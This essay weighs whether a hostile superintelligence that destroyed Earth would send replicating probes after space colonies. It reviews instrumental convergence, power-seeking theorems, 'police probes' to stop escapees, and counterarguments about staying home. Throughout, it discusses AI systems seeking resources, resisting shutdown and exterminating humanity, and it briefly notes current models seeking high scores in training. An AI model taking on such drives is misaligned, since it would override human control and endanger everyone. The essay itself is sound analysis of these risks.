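# Whether a hostile superintelligent AI would expand through space at near light speed

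## The question and the argument about refuges in space

A space refuge is a settlement away from Earth that could keep humanity going if a catastrophe killed everyone on Earth. Scientists, philosophers and rocket builders have proposed such settlements as insurance against asteroid strikes, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. A common reply is that refuges may protect against these threats but not against a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, including science, engineering and strategy. On this view, a superintelligence that could destroy humanity on Earth could also follow people into space, perhaps at close to the speed of light, and destroy them there. Whether that is right depends on what such an AI would want, how fast its machines could travel, and how far away the settlers were when it set out.

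The best-known form of the reply comes from a lunch in about 2012 at the SpaceX rocket factory near Los Angeles, between Elon Musk, the company's founder, and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. According to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the AI companies, Musk explained that he meant to colonize Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis answered that the plan would work so long as superintelligent machines didn't follow and destroy humanity on Mars too. Musk hadn't considered that danger and had no reply. Soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind.

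Other accounts differ. In Time's *The Control Key* (2023), by Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson, Hassabis adds AI to Musk's list of threats. Musk sits silent for almost a minute and later puts $5 million into DeepMind as a way to monitor it. In a Vanity Fair version, which Financial Advisor reprinted, Musk raises the subject himself. He says he wants Mars partly as a refuge in case AI turns on people, and Hassabis, amused, replies that the AI would follow them there. If that version is right, Musk already believed that Mars would protect people from AI, and Hassabis was contradicting him.

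Musk's position has since changed. The investor Peter Thiel claimed in June 2025 that 2024 was the year Musk "stopped believing in Mars", UnHerd (2025) reported, and Thiel thought Hassabis's remark had taken years to sink in. Musk doesn't put it that way. In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a rogue AI wouldn't follow people to Mars, given that Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, would be on the ship with them. Musk replied that he was not sure AI was the main risk he was worried about. He said the important thing was for consciousness and intelligence to spread, and he expected most future intelligence to be artificial, with humans at least "along for the ride". If an AI followed settlers to Mars and killed them, Mars would have failed as a refuge for people, but perhaps not as a refuge for intelligence in general.

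His latest statement is closer to the old worry. In a podcast interview of 1 December 2026, he gave a non-zero chance that a superintelligence "goes rogue and destroys us all, or almost all of us", according to Entrevue's *Elon Musk fears global catastrophe and wants to preserve humanity's knowledge*, and he proposed storing a copy of human knowledge on the Moon, on Mars and in deep space. The archive would be useful to people only in the "almost all" case, where some are left to read it. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* reports that in the same interview he also wondered whether digital minds would be resilient enough to last, and suggested that humans might serve as a safeguard for them. SpaceX is now prioritizing a city on the Moon over one on Mars, though Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon* quotes Musk as saying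 that the company's mission remains the same.

### The refuge argument and Ord's exception

The refuge argument is that self-sufficient settlements away from Earth would let humanity survive a catastrophe on Earth. Arthur C. Clarke complained in the 1950s, long before SpaceX existed, that humanity kept too many eggs in one basket, and Stephen Hawking later warned that a species confined to one planet was a sitting duck for a supervirus, a nuclear war or a malevolent AI. The Economist once dismissed this as "claptrap", arguing that diseases and wars don't kill everybody. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a reply on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, defended the worry. It put the natural risk of human extinction at no more than about one in a million per year, and argued that the risk from human activity is far higher. People, unlike asteroids, can also aim weapons at survivors. Mars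 has advantages against several of these dangers, because the voyage works as a quarantine and an attacker would need weapons that can cross interplanetary space.

Self-sufficiency is a demanding condition. A colony that needs spare parts from Earth would eventually die out if Earth were lost. One reader of the Practical Ethics post pointed out that no settlement in Antarctica, which is far less harsh than Mars, even supports itself economically. The rest of the argument assumes self-sufficiency and concerns whether it would be enough.

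The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), explains why settling other worlds might not protect humanity from extinction. The argument for refuges rests on the way independent risks multiply. If each of *n* worlds has a chance *p* of perishing in a given century, whatever happens to the others, the chance that they all perish is *pⁿ*. If *p* is 10%, the risk of extinction is 10% with one world, 1% with two, and 0.1% with three.

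This works only while the risks are independent. If there is also a probability *q* that a single cause kills every world at once, the chance of extinction becomes *q* + (1 − *q*)*pⁿ*. If *q* is 5% (the figures are only for illustration), that chance is 14.5% with one world and about 6% with two, but settling more worlds can never bring it below 5%.

Ord sorts the known risks by how correlated they are between planets. Disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are correlated to some degree, since trouble on one planet makes trouble on another somewhat more likely. He calls misaligned AI "almost completely correlated" and groups it with vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. He concludes that settling other planets helps but is nowhere near sufficient.

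The pairing with vacuum collapse is open to challenge, because a collapsing vacuum would spread by physical necessity, while an AI would spread only if it had a reason to and could build the machines. The word "almost" also matters, because small chances of escape can add up across colonies. If ten colonies each had an independent 20% chance of escaping a hostile AI, the chance of losing all ten would be about 11%. The chances probably wouldn't be independent, though. An AI that can catch one colony ship can presumably catch another of the same design, so ten similar colonies at similar distances might offer little more protection than one.

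Settling space as insurance against a dangerous AI could also increase the danger, if such an AI can overtake everyone. More people in more places means more groups able to build one, and long travel times would make common safety rules hard to enforce.

### The argument step by step

A misaligned AI is one whose goals conflict with human survival or interests. It is malevolent if it values harm to humans for its own sake, and indifferent if it harms them as a side effect. Either kind is "hostile" if it would destroy humanity. A malevolent AI would seek out distant colonies, while an indifferent one would need some other reason to travel.

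A replicating probe, also called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself and other machinery from material at its destination. An AI could send one such probe to another star instead of a fleet or an army. The energy to launch the probes could come from a Dyson swarm, a large collection of orbiting solar collectors that captures much of a star's output. The Sun gives off roughly two billion times as much light as falls on Earth. Physicists write *c* for the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, so 0.5*c* is half that speed. A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion km.

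The case against refuges then runs as follows.

1. A hostile superintelligence gains control of humanity's home world.
2. It wants to expand beyond that world.
3. Its probes can travel faster than human colonists.
4. The probes reach every colony.
5. They destroy the colonies they reach.
6. So colonies in space give no protection against a hostile superintelligence.

The AI would have to meet several conditions to reach every colony, though people usually say only that it would follow. Faster probes, for instance, would still have to find the colonies and set out in time. A malevolent AI wouldn't need to want to expand, because it could chase the colonists and then go home. An indifferent AI would need a motive for expansion, and the usual candidate is that energy, matter and security are useful for almost any goal.

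Each step has critics:

- **Control of the home world.** The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect people to keep control of advanced AI, in which case the argument never starts.
- **The wish to expand.** The astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that advanced civilizations build empires, and the futurist John Smart expects them to turn inward.
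- **Greater speed.** Truthdig's *Humans Will Never Colonize Mars* argues that only artificial "posthumans" could settle other planets; if so, the colonists might travel as fast as the probes.
- **Reaching every colony.** Ord's own later work on cosmology describes how distant galaxies slip permanently out of reach, which implies that a late pursuer could miss some colonies.
- **Destroying them.** Matthew Rendall has objected to Ord that distant colonies might survive, and Musk told Patel that wiping out humanity would gain an AI only a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells.
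- **No protection at all.** The Practical Ethics post accepts that a malevolent AI is unlikely to leave one world alone, but holds that dispersal still improves survival and buys time to respond.

Musk's point about robots is weaker than it looks because it shows only that an indifferent AI has little to gain from human bodies. It doesn't cover an AI that sees a colony as a future rival. Musk was also describing an AI that finds people interesting, and a hostile AI might not.

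### Three distances

The strength of the argument depends heavily on where the colony is. Mars, the nearest stars and other galaxies are at such different distances that they raise separate questions.

Mars is between about 3 and 22 light-minutes from Earth, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. An AI would not need near-light speed to reach it. Existing rockets make the trip in well under a year, and an AI that controlled Earth's industry could send warheads the same way. It might not even need a rocket, since software can travel by radio, and Patel's question assumes that the AI is already on board. One commenter on the Practical Ethics post argued that whoever can kill everyone on Earth, including the people in bunkers and submarines, will find a Mars colony easy to destroy. Hassabis's retort is therefore strongest for Mars, the place he was talking about. The main open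 questions there are whether the AI would bother to attack and whether a few months' warning would help the settlers. A city on the Moon, just over one light-second away, would have days of warning at most.

The same commenter thought that people would be "genuinely safer" once they had gone interstellar. The nearest star to the Sun, Proxima Centauri, is 4.24 light-years away, or about 40 trillion km, some 100,000 times as far as Mars at its most distant. Voyager 1, which is leaving the solar system at about 17 km per second, would take around 75,000 years to travel that far, while a craft at 0.5c would take eight and a half. Much therefore depends on speed and on the head start, the time between a colony ship's departure and the launch of the AI's pursuing probes. Distance also hinders the AI, because sending a question to a probe at Proxima and receiving the answer would take more than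 eight years. Whatever the AI sends there must therefore act on its own judgement, and the AI has to be willing to let it.

Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years from Earth, roughly 600,000 times as far as Proxima. Over such a distance, a slightly faster pursuer can overcome a head start of centuries. But the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which steadily carries the more remote galaxies beyond the reach of anything that has not yet set out. Colonists bound for one of those galaxies could arrive at a place that no probe launched later could reach, even at the speed of light.

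## The case that a hostile AI would expand as fast as it could

An AI that had taken control of Earth would still need a reason to send anything to another star. Most people who expect it to do so argue that it would seek more matter and energy because these are useful for almost any goal. They don't assume that it would be curious, proud or vengeful.

### From almost any goal to more matter and energy

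The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this reasoning in a 2008 paper on what he called the "basic AI drives". *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, lists them as self-improvement, keeping one's goals unchanged, self-protection, acquiring resources, and rational economic behaviour. A drive in this sense is a course of action that a capable system would arrive at by working out how to achieve its goals, rather than an urge that somebody builds in.

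The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. According to the thesis, some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The simplest example is staying in existence, since a robot can't fetch coffee if it has been destroyed. Bostrom's list also includes acquiring resources and improving technology, the two that matter most for travel between stars.

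Suppose an AI's final goal is to prove as many mathematical theorems as it can. Bostrom also holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent AI could have a goal as odd as this one. It would need computers, which take matter to build and energy to run. A Dyson swarm would let it prove vastly more theorems than a few power stations would, and a second swarm around a similar star would double the total. The goal is open-ended, meaning that more is better at every scale, so it gives the AI no reason to stop there. The same is true of making paperclips or copies of a favourite poem.

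The AI then weighs the gain from each new star against the resources needed to reach it, which are very small if one replicating probe is enough. Leaving a star alone also wastes light that the AI could use to prove more theorems. An AI with an open-ended goal therefore has reason to expand unless expansion would damage another of its goals, or it cares so little about the far future that the returns come too late to matter.

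### Olson's argument from accidents

S. Jay Olson, a physicist at Boise State University, applied this reasoning to the whole universe. His *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015) describes advanced civilisations that appear at random places, a few of which release self-copying probes in every direction. Each of these few civilisations becomes the centre of a growing sphere. Olson calls an expansion aggressive if its frontier moves at a large fraction of the probes' own speed. He assumes that such expanders will take far more territory than any species that spreads slowly under population pressure.

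Olson's account of the motive is close to Omohundro's. A civilisation that has reached the limits of technology on its home world can increase its abilities further only by using more resources. Olson admits that he can only speculate about what it would do with them. He suggests that it might build a brain a billion light-years across, or rearrange the matter in a region so that cosmic expansion no longer pulls it apart.

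Olson doesn't claim that most civilisations would behave like this. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (2021), which uses the same kind of model, uses *q* for the fraction of civilisations at humanity's stage that go on to expand across the cosmos. Suppose *q* is one in a thousand. For every 999 civilisations that keep to their home systems, one gains control of perhaps thousands of superclusters, each containing many thousands of galaxies, and so holds nearly all the resources that any civilisation controls.

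The exception could arise by accident. In his 2015 paper, Olson imagines people switching on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and too few safeguards. The AI would have no reason to stop at the edge of its home world, solar system or galaxy, whether or not its makers wanted to expand. Olson (2017) writes in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that even if advanced aliens tend to be monks who have given up all worldly gain, an accident with a carelessly designed superintelligence is "potentially one of the largest observable phenomena in the universe".

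This argument is strong on who ends up owning the universe, but weaker on whether distant colonies would be safe. It relies on selection among many civilisations, which doesn't make any particular AI more likely to expand. For human colonists, only the AI that destroyed Earth matters. If one hostile AI in a hundred were an expander, Olson's picture of the cosmos could be correct, and ninety-nine out of a hundred species with distant colonies would still never see a probe. To reach a conclusion about a single AI, Olson has to rely on Omohundro and Bostrom's view of AI drives, which he adopts without arguing for it.

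### Fast probes and early launches

If an AI wants as much of the universe as possible, the speed of its probes affects how much it can get, because the universe's accelerating expansion limits how far anything can travel. Cosmologists often measure this limit on a map that keeps galaxies fixed at their present distances from one another. A traveller moving at a fixed speed covers less of the map with each successive billion years. Olson calculates that even light leaving now will never get further than about 16.7 billion light-years on this map. This distance is called the event horizon, and nothing sent now can ever reach places beyond it.

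A probe's reach is 16.7 billion light-years multiplied by its speed as a fraction of *c*. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the amount of matter within reach grows with the cube of the probe's speed.

| Speed of the probes | Greatest distance (billion light-years) | Share of the volume that light could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 8.4 | 12.5% |
| 0.8*c* | 13.4 | 51% |
| 0.9*c* | 15.0 | 73% |
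| 0.99*c* | 16.5 | 97% |

These figures assume that the probes keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies they pass. A coasting probe would gradually slow down because of cosmic expansion and would not get as far.

The horizon also shrinks while an AI waits. On the map, its radius of 16.7 billion light-years decreases by one light-year per year, so the volume inside it shrinks by about one part in 5.6 billion a year. If the reachable region held ten billion galaxies, about two of them would become unreachable every year.

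Olson concludes that a civilisation that wants to combine resources on the largest scales should move as quickly and aggressively as possible. His own horizon calculation supports travelling fast, but not rushing to start. A delay of a thousand years would lose the AI about one part in 5.6 million of what it could otherwise reach. Making the probes 1% faster would gain it 3%, as much as it would lose by waiting some 170 million years. An AI that cared only about its final share of the universe should therefore build very fast probes, even if perfecting them took a million years, unless it had some reason other than cosmology to hurry.

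The calculations also depend on distant matter being useful where it is. That holds for an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, but an AI that wants the answer to a question needs the answer sent home. The outward trip and the reply must then fit within the same 16.7 billion light-years. Even with probes at the speed of light, this halves the distance from which anything can come back and cuts the useful volume to an eighth. That volume still holds an enormous amount of matter, though an AI that wants its results within a few centuries could use only the nearest stars.

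### Motives that need no appetite for resources

An AI with no use for distant galaxies might still want to control them. In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then both at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, ask why a civilisation that could send probes across the reachable universe would do so. They calculated that the launches would take at most about six hours of the Sun's energy output, so even a weak motive might be enough.

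One motive Armstrong and Sandberg give for expanding quickly is to stop groups within a civilisation, such as criminals or the oppressed, from escaping the dominant group. Because the universe is expanding, a group that heads for the edge of the reachable region fast enough may be impossible to catch by the time anyone works out which way it went. Alternatively, many ships could leave in different directions, so that pursuers can't catch them all. The dominant group's best response is to cover most of the universe first with what Armstrong and Sandberg call "police probes". These could sit unnoticed for as long as necessary, leave the resources around them unused, and act only against unauthorised changes.

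Armstrong and Sandberg had in mind aliens and future humans, whose societies could contain many factions. A single AI might have no factions, but if colony ships had already left, some humans would have escaped it. They could eventually build a second superintelligence, and the first might prefer to prevent that. Police probes are therefore probably the most serious threat to distant colonies that the case for expansion raises, because they would target colonists directly.

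A hostile AI might also expand to protect itself against disaster. A civilisation confined to a few stars is vulnerable to a nearby supernova or gamma-ray burst, and one confined to a single galaxy is vulnerable to war within it. Spreading out reduces both risks. This is the refuge argument applied to the AI itself, and it has the same limits, since backup copies that closely resemble each other might all fail in the same way.

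The last motive is to pre-empt rivals. Suppose every advanced civilisation would be content to leave the universe empty, but none wants another to seize galaxies and use them against it. Each expects the others to reason the same way and knows that its own defensive measures will look like an attack. Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that no civilisation has a good reason to wait, since seizing the universe first takes few resources and always minimises the risk.

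Under Olson's equations, a civilisation that starts expanding long after a rival can lose most of its potential territory. Suppose a young civilisation sees another just starting to expand three billion light-years away. The light took billions of years to arrive, so the other civilisation's frontier is already much closer. If both expand at 0.9*c*, the latecomer ends up with about 6% of the volume it could have had alone. At 0.5*c*, it ends up with about 35%. But these losses come from a lead of billions of years. Against a rival that far away, launching one year earlier moves the eventual border by half a light-year at most.

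Expanding to pre-empt rivals also doesn't always make sense. A civilisation that spreads everywhere will meet any neighbours it has, and they may treat the arrival of its probes as the start of a war. Pre-emption makes sense only if the AI thinks rivals are likely enough, and an encounter with them bad enough, that meeting them later would be worse than meeting them now.

The motives differ in how much expansion they call for, and in what would make an AI hurry.

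| Motive | How far the AI would need to go | What would make it hurry |
|---|---|---|
| More matter and energy | As far as its probes can reach | Very little, on a scale of centuries |
| Stopping escapes | Anywhere that people have fled or could flee | The departure of a ship |
| Insurance | A few well-separated systems, or a few galaxies | Signs of a coming disaster |
| Pre-empting rivals | Out to the rivals' own borders | A rival close to home |

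Only the first calls for the whole reachable universe regardless of what anyone else does. Haste comes mostly from the other three.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on an AI that is never satisfied

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI, argue that a hostile AI would expand through space in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. *Resources for Chapter 5* notes that the book responds to a common hope that an AI would leave people alone because the universe is so big. They reply that an AI doesn't have to choose between Earth's resources and those elsewhere, because it can have both.

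*Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a page of the supplement, argues that an AI with a thousand goals could always use more if 999 of them were easy to satisfy and one was not. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to human wants. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land stockpiles oxygen canisters, because the want for oxygen is easy to satisfy. The wish to make the world better is not, so a person with both wants can always use more.

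An AI might keep acting even after it seems to have achieved its goal. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI whose only aim is to paint a particular car red. Once the car is red, the AI could still use energy to become more certain that it is red and to build defences so that nobody can ever paint it blue. It might also guard the car against aliens who could arrive millions of years later. They argue that the more complicated the AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one will be hard or impossible to satisfy fully.

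This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would ever run out of uses for resources, but it doesn't show that the AI would go and get them. The last galaxy might raise its confidence only very slightly above 99.9999999%, and that is worth doing only if the effort and the risk are smaller still. Having more goals makes it more likely that one of them can never be fully satisfied, but also that expansion would threaten one of them, for example by creating distant copies that the AI can't supervise.

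Yudkowsky and Soares's main conclusion is about Earth and doesn't depend on limitless expansion. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* they say the most likely result of a rush to build such an AI is that it wipes out humanity while consuming the Earth for resources. They also allow that an AI might want only a few solar systems' worth of resources. It would still start with Earth, because it would be built there, and people would die as a side effect. Such an AI would be as dangerous to a colony on Mars as one that expanded without limit, but it might never reach a colony a thousand light-years away unless it saw the colonists as a threat.

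### What the critics of instrumental convergence dispute

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Arguments about AI catastrophe need a still stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

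Thorstad finds least support for the step from an unwanted goal to a catastrophic one. An AI that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned in a sense, but harmless. He accepts that training can instil the wrong goals. In one experiment he cites, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. But he argues that such examples come mostly from very simple systems and that language models understand much more. When he told GPT-4o that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer to a question and still not act on it.

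These doubts mainly concern whether an AI would turn on humanity at all. The dispute about refuges assumes that a hostile AI has already destroyed everyone on Earth. Such an AI plainly lacks the scruples that stop Thorstad from robbing banks, so that part of his objection no longer applies. The part about degree still does, because wanting enough power to be safe from humans doesn't imply wanting every galaxy within reach. Even if the arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit succeeded, none of them would show that an AI wanted that much.

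Some researchers have tried to prove that power-seeking is the normal case. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, describes an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. The power that the agent has in a state *s* is

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward in the present state, and *V*\* is the value of the best plan that starts there. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more the agent cares about later rewards. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well from the present state on, whatever the agent turns out to want.

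The proof works by counting. Suppose an agent can switch itself off, which leaves it in one final state, or stay on and choose between two others. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these states, and in four of them the best state is one the agent can reach only by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the set of futures available after one choice contains a copy of the set available after another, then at least as many arrangements of the values favour the first choice as the second. They also conjecture that such agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An AI that can send out probes has many more possible futures than one that can't, so the same counting seems to favour expansion.

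Thorstad objects that the theorems are about keeping options open, with avoiding shutdown as the main example, and that Turner and colleagues offer little argument for the step from there to grabbing resources. He also challenges their counting with an imaginary place called Dreamland, which an agent can enter but never leave. Dreamland contains an enormous number of connected states where the agent only counts sheep. If it is big enough, the theorem implies that most ways of shuffling the values favour going in. Either telling dangerous AIs about Dreamland would easily neutralise them, or an intelligent agent would see that the states are all much alike and ignore how many there are. Thorstad sympathises with the second answer, but it also undermines the original count.

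The same worry applies to space, because distant galaxies give an AI extra options only if it cares about what happens in them. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it actually has. If an agent most wants to be switched off, it will switch itself off, no matter how many agents with shuffled versions of its values would refuse. The proportion of possible values that favour expansion is a guide to real AIs only if training picks values roughly at random, and nobody has shown that it does.

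Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. According to Thorstad, Gallow's formal work finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But removing humans could close options, because it leaves fewer agents to deal with. An agent biased towards keeping its options open also need not try to make them as secure as possible.

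*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) is the most careful attempt to defend the thesis, and responds to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, drops Turner's assumptions about rewards. He considers any agent that picks the option with the best expected outcome according to its own preferences, and supposes that we know nothing about those preferences. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of outcomes or of probabilities over outcomes. Under all four of Tarsney's slightly different definitions of power, an agent with random preferences is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the less powerful one, and under three of them it is more likely to.

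But many pairs of options can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one of them to a probability of one half, leaving one sixth for each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome will take the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that values only one outcome will take the second, which gives it a one-half chance of that outcome instead of one third.

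An AI in control of a solar system could face a similar choice. If it were easily satisfied, it might put everything into protecting what it already had. If it valued only some vast achievement, it would have much more reason to expand to other galaxies. Tarsney thinks that convergence predicts behaviour best when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. A superintelligence with replicating probes seems to fit that description. But he makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power, which might include a superintelligence with sole control of the Sun.

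The behaviour of current AI doesn't settle whether a hostile superintelligence would expand as fast as it could. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports signs that current models seek high scores or favourable selection in training, and notes that developers could satisfy some of these wants very cheaply. These signs are evidence of unintended goals but not of an open-ended desire for resources, and they reveal little about what a superintelligence would want once nobody could stop it.

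Across goals in general, the arguments show at most a tendency to expand. But an AI would almost certainly expand if it had an open-ended goal that distant matter could serve where it is, and if probes took few resources and didn't endanger anything else it cared about. No argument so far shows that most hostile AIs would meet these conditions. They are more likely to meet them than AIs in general, because an open-ended goal is one of the main reasons an AI might have for destroying humanity. But an AI might also destroy humanity because it feared being switched off, or because it had a much more limited goal that happened to require Earth's resources.

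The difference between a tendency to seek power and a near-certainty of seeking it matters more for refuges than for the danger to Earth. Tarsney says a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. The same odds would be fairly good for colonists, because if half of the AIs that could destroy Earth never sent anything to another star, a self-sufficient colony there would be safe from those AIs however fast a probe could travel.

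## The case that a superintelligence would develop its home system instead

Writers who expect advanced intelligence to stay in one place argue mainly that it would gain more by making better use of the matter and energy around it than by travelling for more. Most of them had aliens or humanity's distant descendants in mind, so only some of their reasons apply to an AI that had just killed everyone on Earth.

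### Ćirković's city-state

Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, compares two simple models of an advanced civilisation. The "Empire-State" spreads from star to star, uses resources over a huge volume and keeps increasing its numbers. The "City-State" uses the resources of its home planetary system, and perhaps a few neighbouring systems, and concentrates on doing everything, above all computing, as efficiently as possible. Ćirković admits that both models are extreme, but he expects real civilisations to be closer to the city-state.

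Ćirković's main argument is about motive. He assumes that advanced civilisations will be "postbiological", made up of robots, minds running on computers, or something similar. Living things spread because natural selection favoured ancestors that left many offspring and filled every available niche. A mind that can copy itself whenever it likes has no genes to pass on and no competitors for its niche, so Ćirković sees no reason for it to inherit the urge to spread. He complains that enthusiasts for a machine future expect machines to use new means to pursue Darwinian goals.

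He also thinks that size makes a civilisation less efficient, because messages take longer, carry less and pick up noise. A city-state would not soon run short of energy either. Stars turn less than 1% of their mass into energy by fusion, and Ćirković points out that the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times as much. If an AI could convert the Sun's whole mass into energy, it could maintain the Sun's present output for about 15 trillion years.

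He also argues that empires cost more than they return, destroy life on other worlds, and tempt their rulers to use their armies at home. He adds that city-states have been far more common in human history than empires, though he considers this his weakest argument.

An AI that had already exterminated humanity would presumably have no ethical objection to building an empire. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that an AI would want resources because they help it achieve its goal, not because natural selection gave it a drive to spread. The argument about motive therefore doesn't answer them, though it is a good answer to anyone who thinks that machines will spread because life does.

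An AI that becomes more efficient still has a reason to expand. If it learns to prove a thousand times as many theorems with each joule, it can also prove a thousand times as many with the energy of a second star. It could even send the improved designs by radio to machines already there. Efficiency would keep the AI at home only if it had a fixed amount of work to do.

Ćirković later co-wrote a paper that starts from the opposite assumption, that nearly all goals benefit from more resources. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) considers civilisations that expand over large volumes before they settle down.

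Even a city-state might not leave its neighbours alone. Ćirković expects it to watch the galaxy closely with tiny interstellar probes, much as Greek city-states kept agents and scouts abroad. It might also bring resources home from nearby systems. He also mentions that efficient city-states might "contain" neighbours who tried to build empires. Human colonists who settled one star after another could look like empire-builders.

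### Smart's inner space

John Smart goes further than Ćirković. In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), he proposes that every sufficiently advanced civilisation moves into "inner space", his term for ever smaller, denser and more efficient arrangements of matter. In the definition quoted in Messerly's *The "Transcension Hypothesis" and the "Fermi Paradox"* (2016), these lead eventually to "a black-hole-like destination".

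The physical idea behind this is that signals, which cannot travel faster than light, take less time to cross a smaller machine. At light speed, a signal takes three billionths of a second to cross a computer one metre wide, and a thousandth of that to cross one a millimetre wide. The website Centauri Dreams describes Smart's version as "STEM compression", for space, time, energy and matter. Compression could in principle continue down to the Planck scale, far smaller than an atom, where present physics stops being reliable.

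Smart bases his belief that all civilisations will take this path on an analogy with biology. Evolution is unpredictable, but the development of an embryo is not, which is why identical twins turn out so much alike. If turning inward is a stage of development, then civilisations that remain in ordinary space are "developmental failures" and very rare among mature ones, according to a passage reproduced in Mind Matters' *The Aliens Exist—But Evolved Into Virtual Reality at a Nanoscale* (2020). Smart has since put it more cautiously. The subtitle of his 2012 paper claims that advanced civilisations "invariably" leave the universe, but in *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) he describes the hypothesis as the idea that they "may be" fated to turn inward.

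The analogy with embryos is weak. Embryos develop reliably because selection over a very long line of ancestors removed the genes that made development go wrong, and nobody has shown that civilisations have anything like the genes that remained. Smart allows that young civilisations might do a little engineering on a galactic scale before they turn inward. A hostile AI that had just destroyed humanity would be young, so it might send out probes first even if Smart is right about its final state.

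### The delay problem for fast minds

The argument about delay is better when it starts from the speed of thought, as it does in Jacob Cannell's LessWrong forum post *Subjective relativity, time dilation and divergence*. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while electronic circuits switch billions of times a second. Cannell estimates that an AI built like a brain, but out of electronics, could think about a million times as fast as a person. It would experience a year roughly every thirty seconds, and would perceive light as travelling at 300 metres per second, about as fast as an airliner.

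| Path of the signal | Time on a clock | Time for a mind a million times as fast as a human one |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 19 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| Sun to Earth | 8.3 minutes | 16 years |
| Sun to Neptune | 4.2 hours | 475 years |
| Sun to Proxima Centauri and back | 8.5 years | 8.5 million years |

Cannell compares these delays with human history. When news took months to cross a continent, beliefs and dialects changed faster than word of the changes could spread, and groups drifted apart. The telegraph and the internet reversed this. An AI thinking a million times as fast as a person would again face delays like those before the telegraph, even if all its parts were on Earth. At a billion times human speed, light would seem to travel only 30 cm per second (Cannell's figure of 300 is ten times too high), and a single mind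 would have to fit inside a desktop computer. He concludes that complexity grows "inwards, not outwards".

Readers of the post raised several objections. One said that if he were a fast mind and got bored of watching a bullet cross a room, he would go to sleep for a few milliseconds. Sandberg and colleagues similarly argue that advanced civilisations could slow their thinking or hibernate until something worth waiting for arrived. A mind that did either could make a journey of 8.5 million subjective years feel shorter.

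Delay is also a problem inside the home system. A message across a Dyson swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would take 32 subjective years. An AI that couldn't tolerate such delays would stay in one building rather than make a swarm. If it did make one, it would already have learned to rely on parts it could consult only once in a subjective lifetime, and Proxima would present the same problem with longer delays.

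Another difficulty is that Cannell himself predicts fast minds will drift apart. He thinks a single agent is unlikely to control everything when minds run at the highest speeds. But if the AI splits into millions of separate cultures, no one can decide that they will all stay home. Several readers noted that expansion would require only one culture that wanted it.

Communication delay does rule out a single mind with parts in two star systems. But an AI that only wants more paperclips doesn't need such a mind, since a machine at Proxima can make them for centuries without further instructions, though it might not stay loyal. Ćirković and Robert Bradbury use the delay argument in a paper about the galaxy's colder regions, but they make an exception for the simplest interstellar drones. A drone sent to wreck a colony might be fairly simple.

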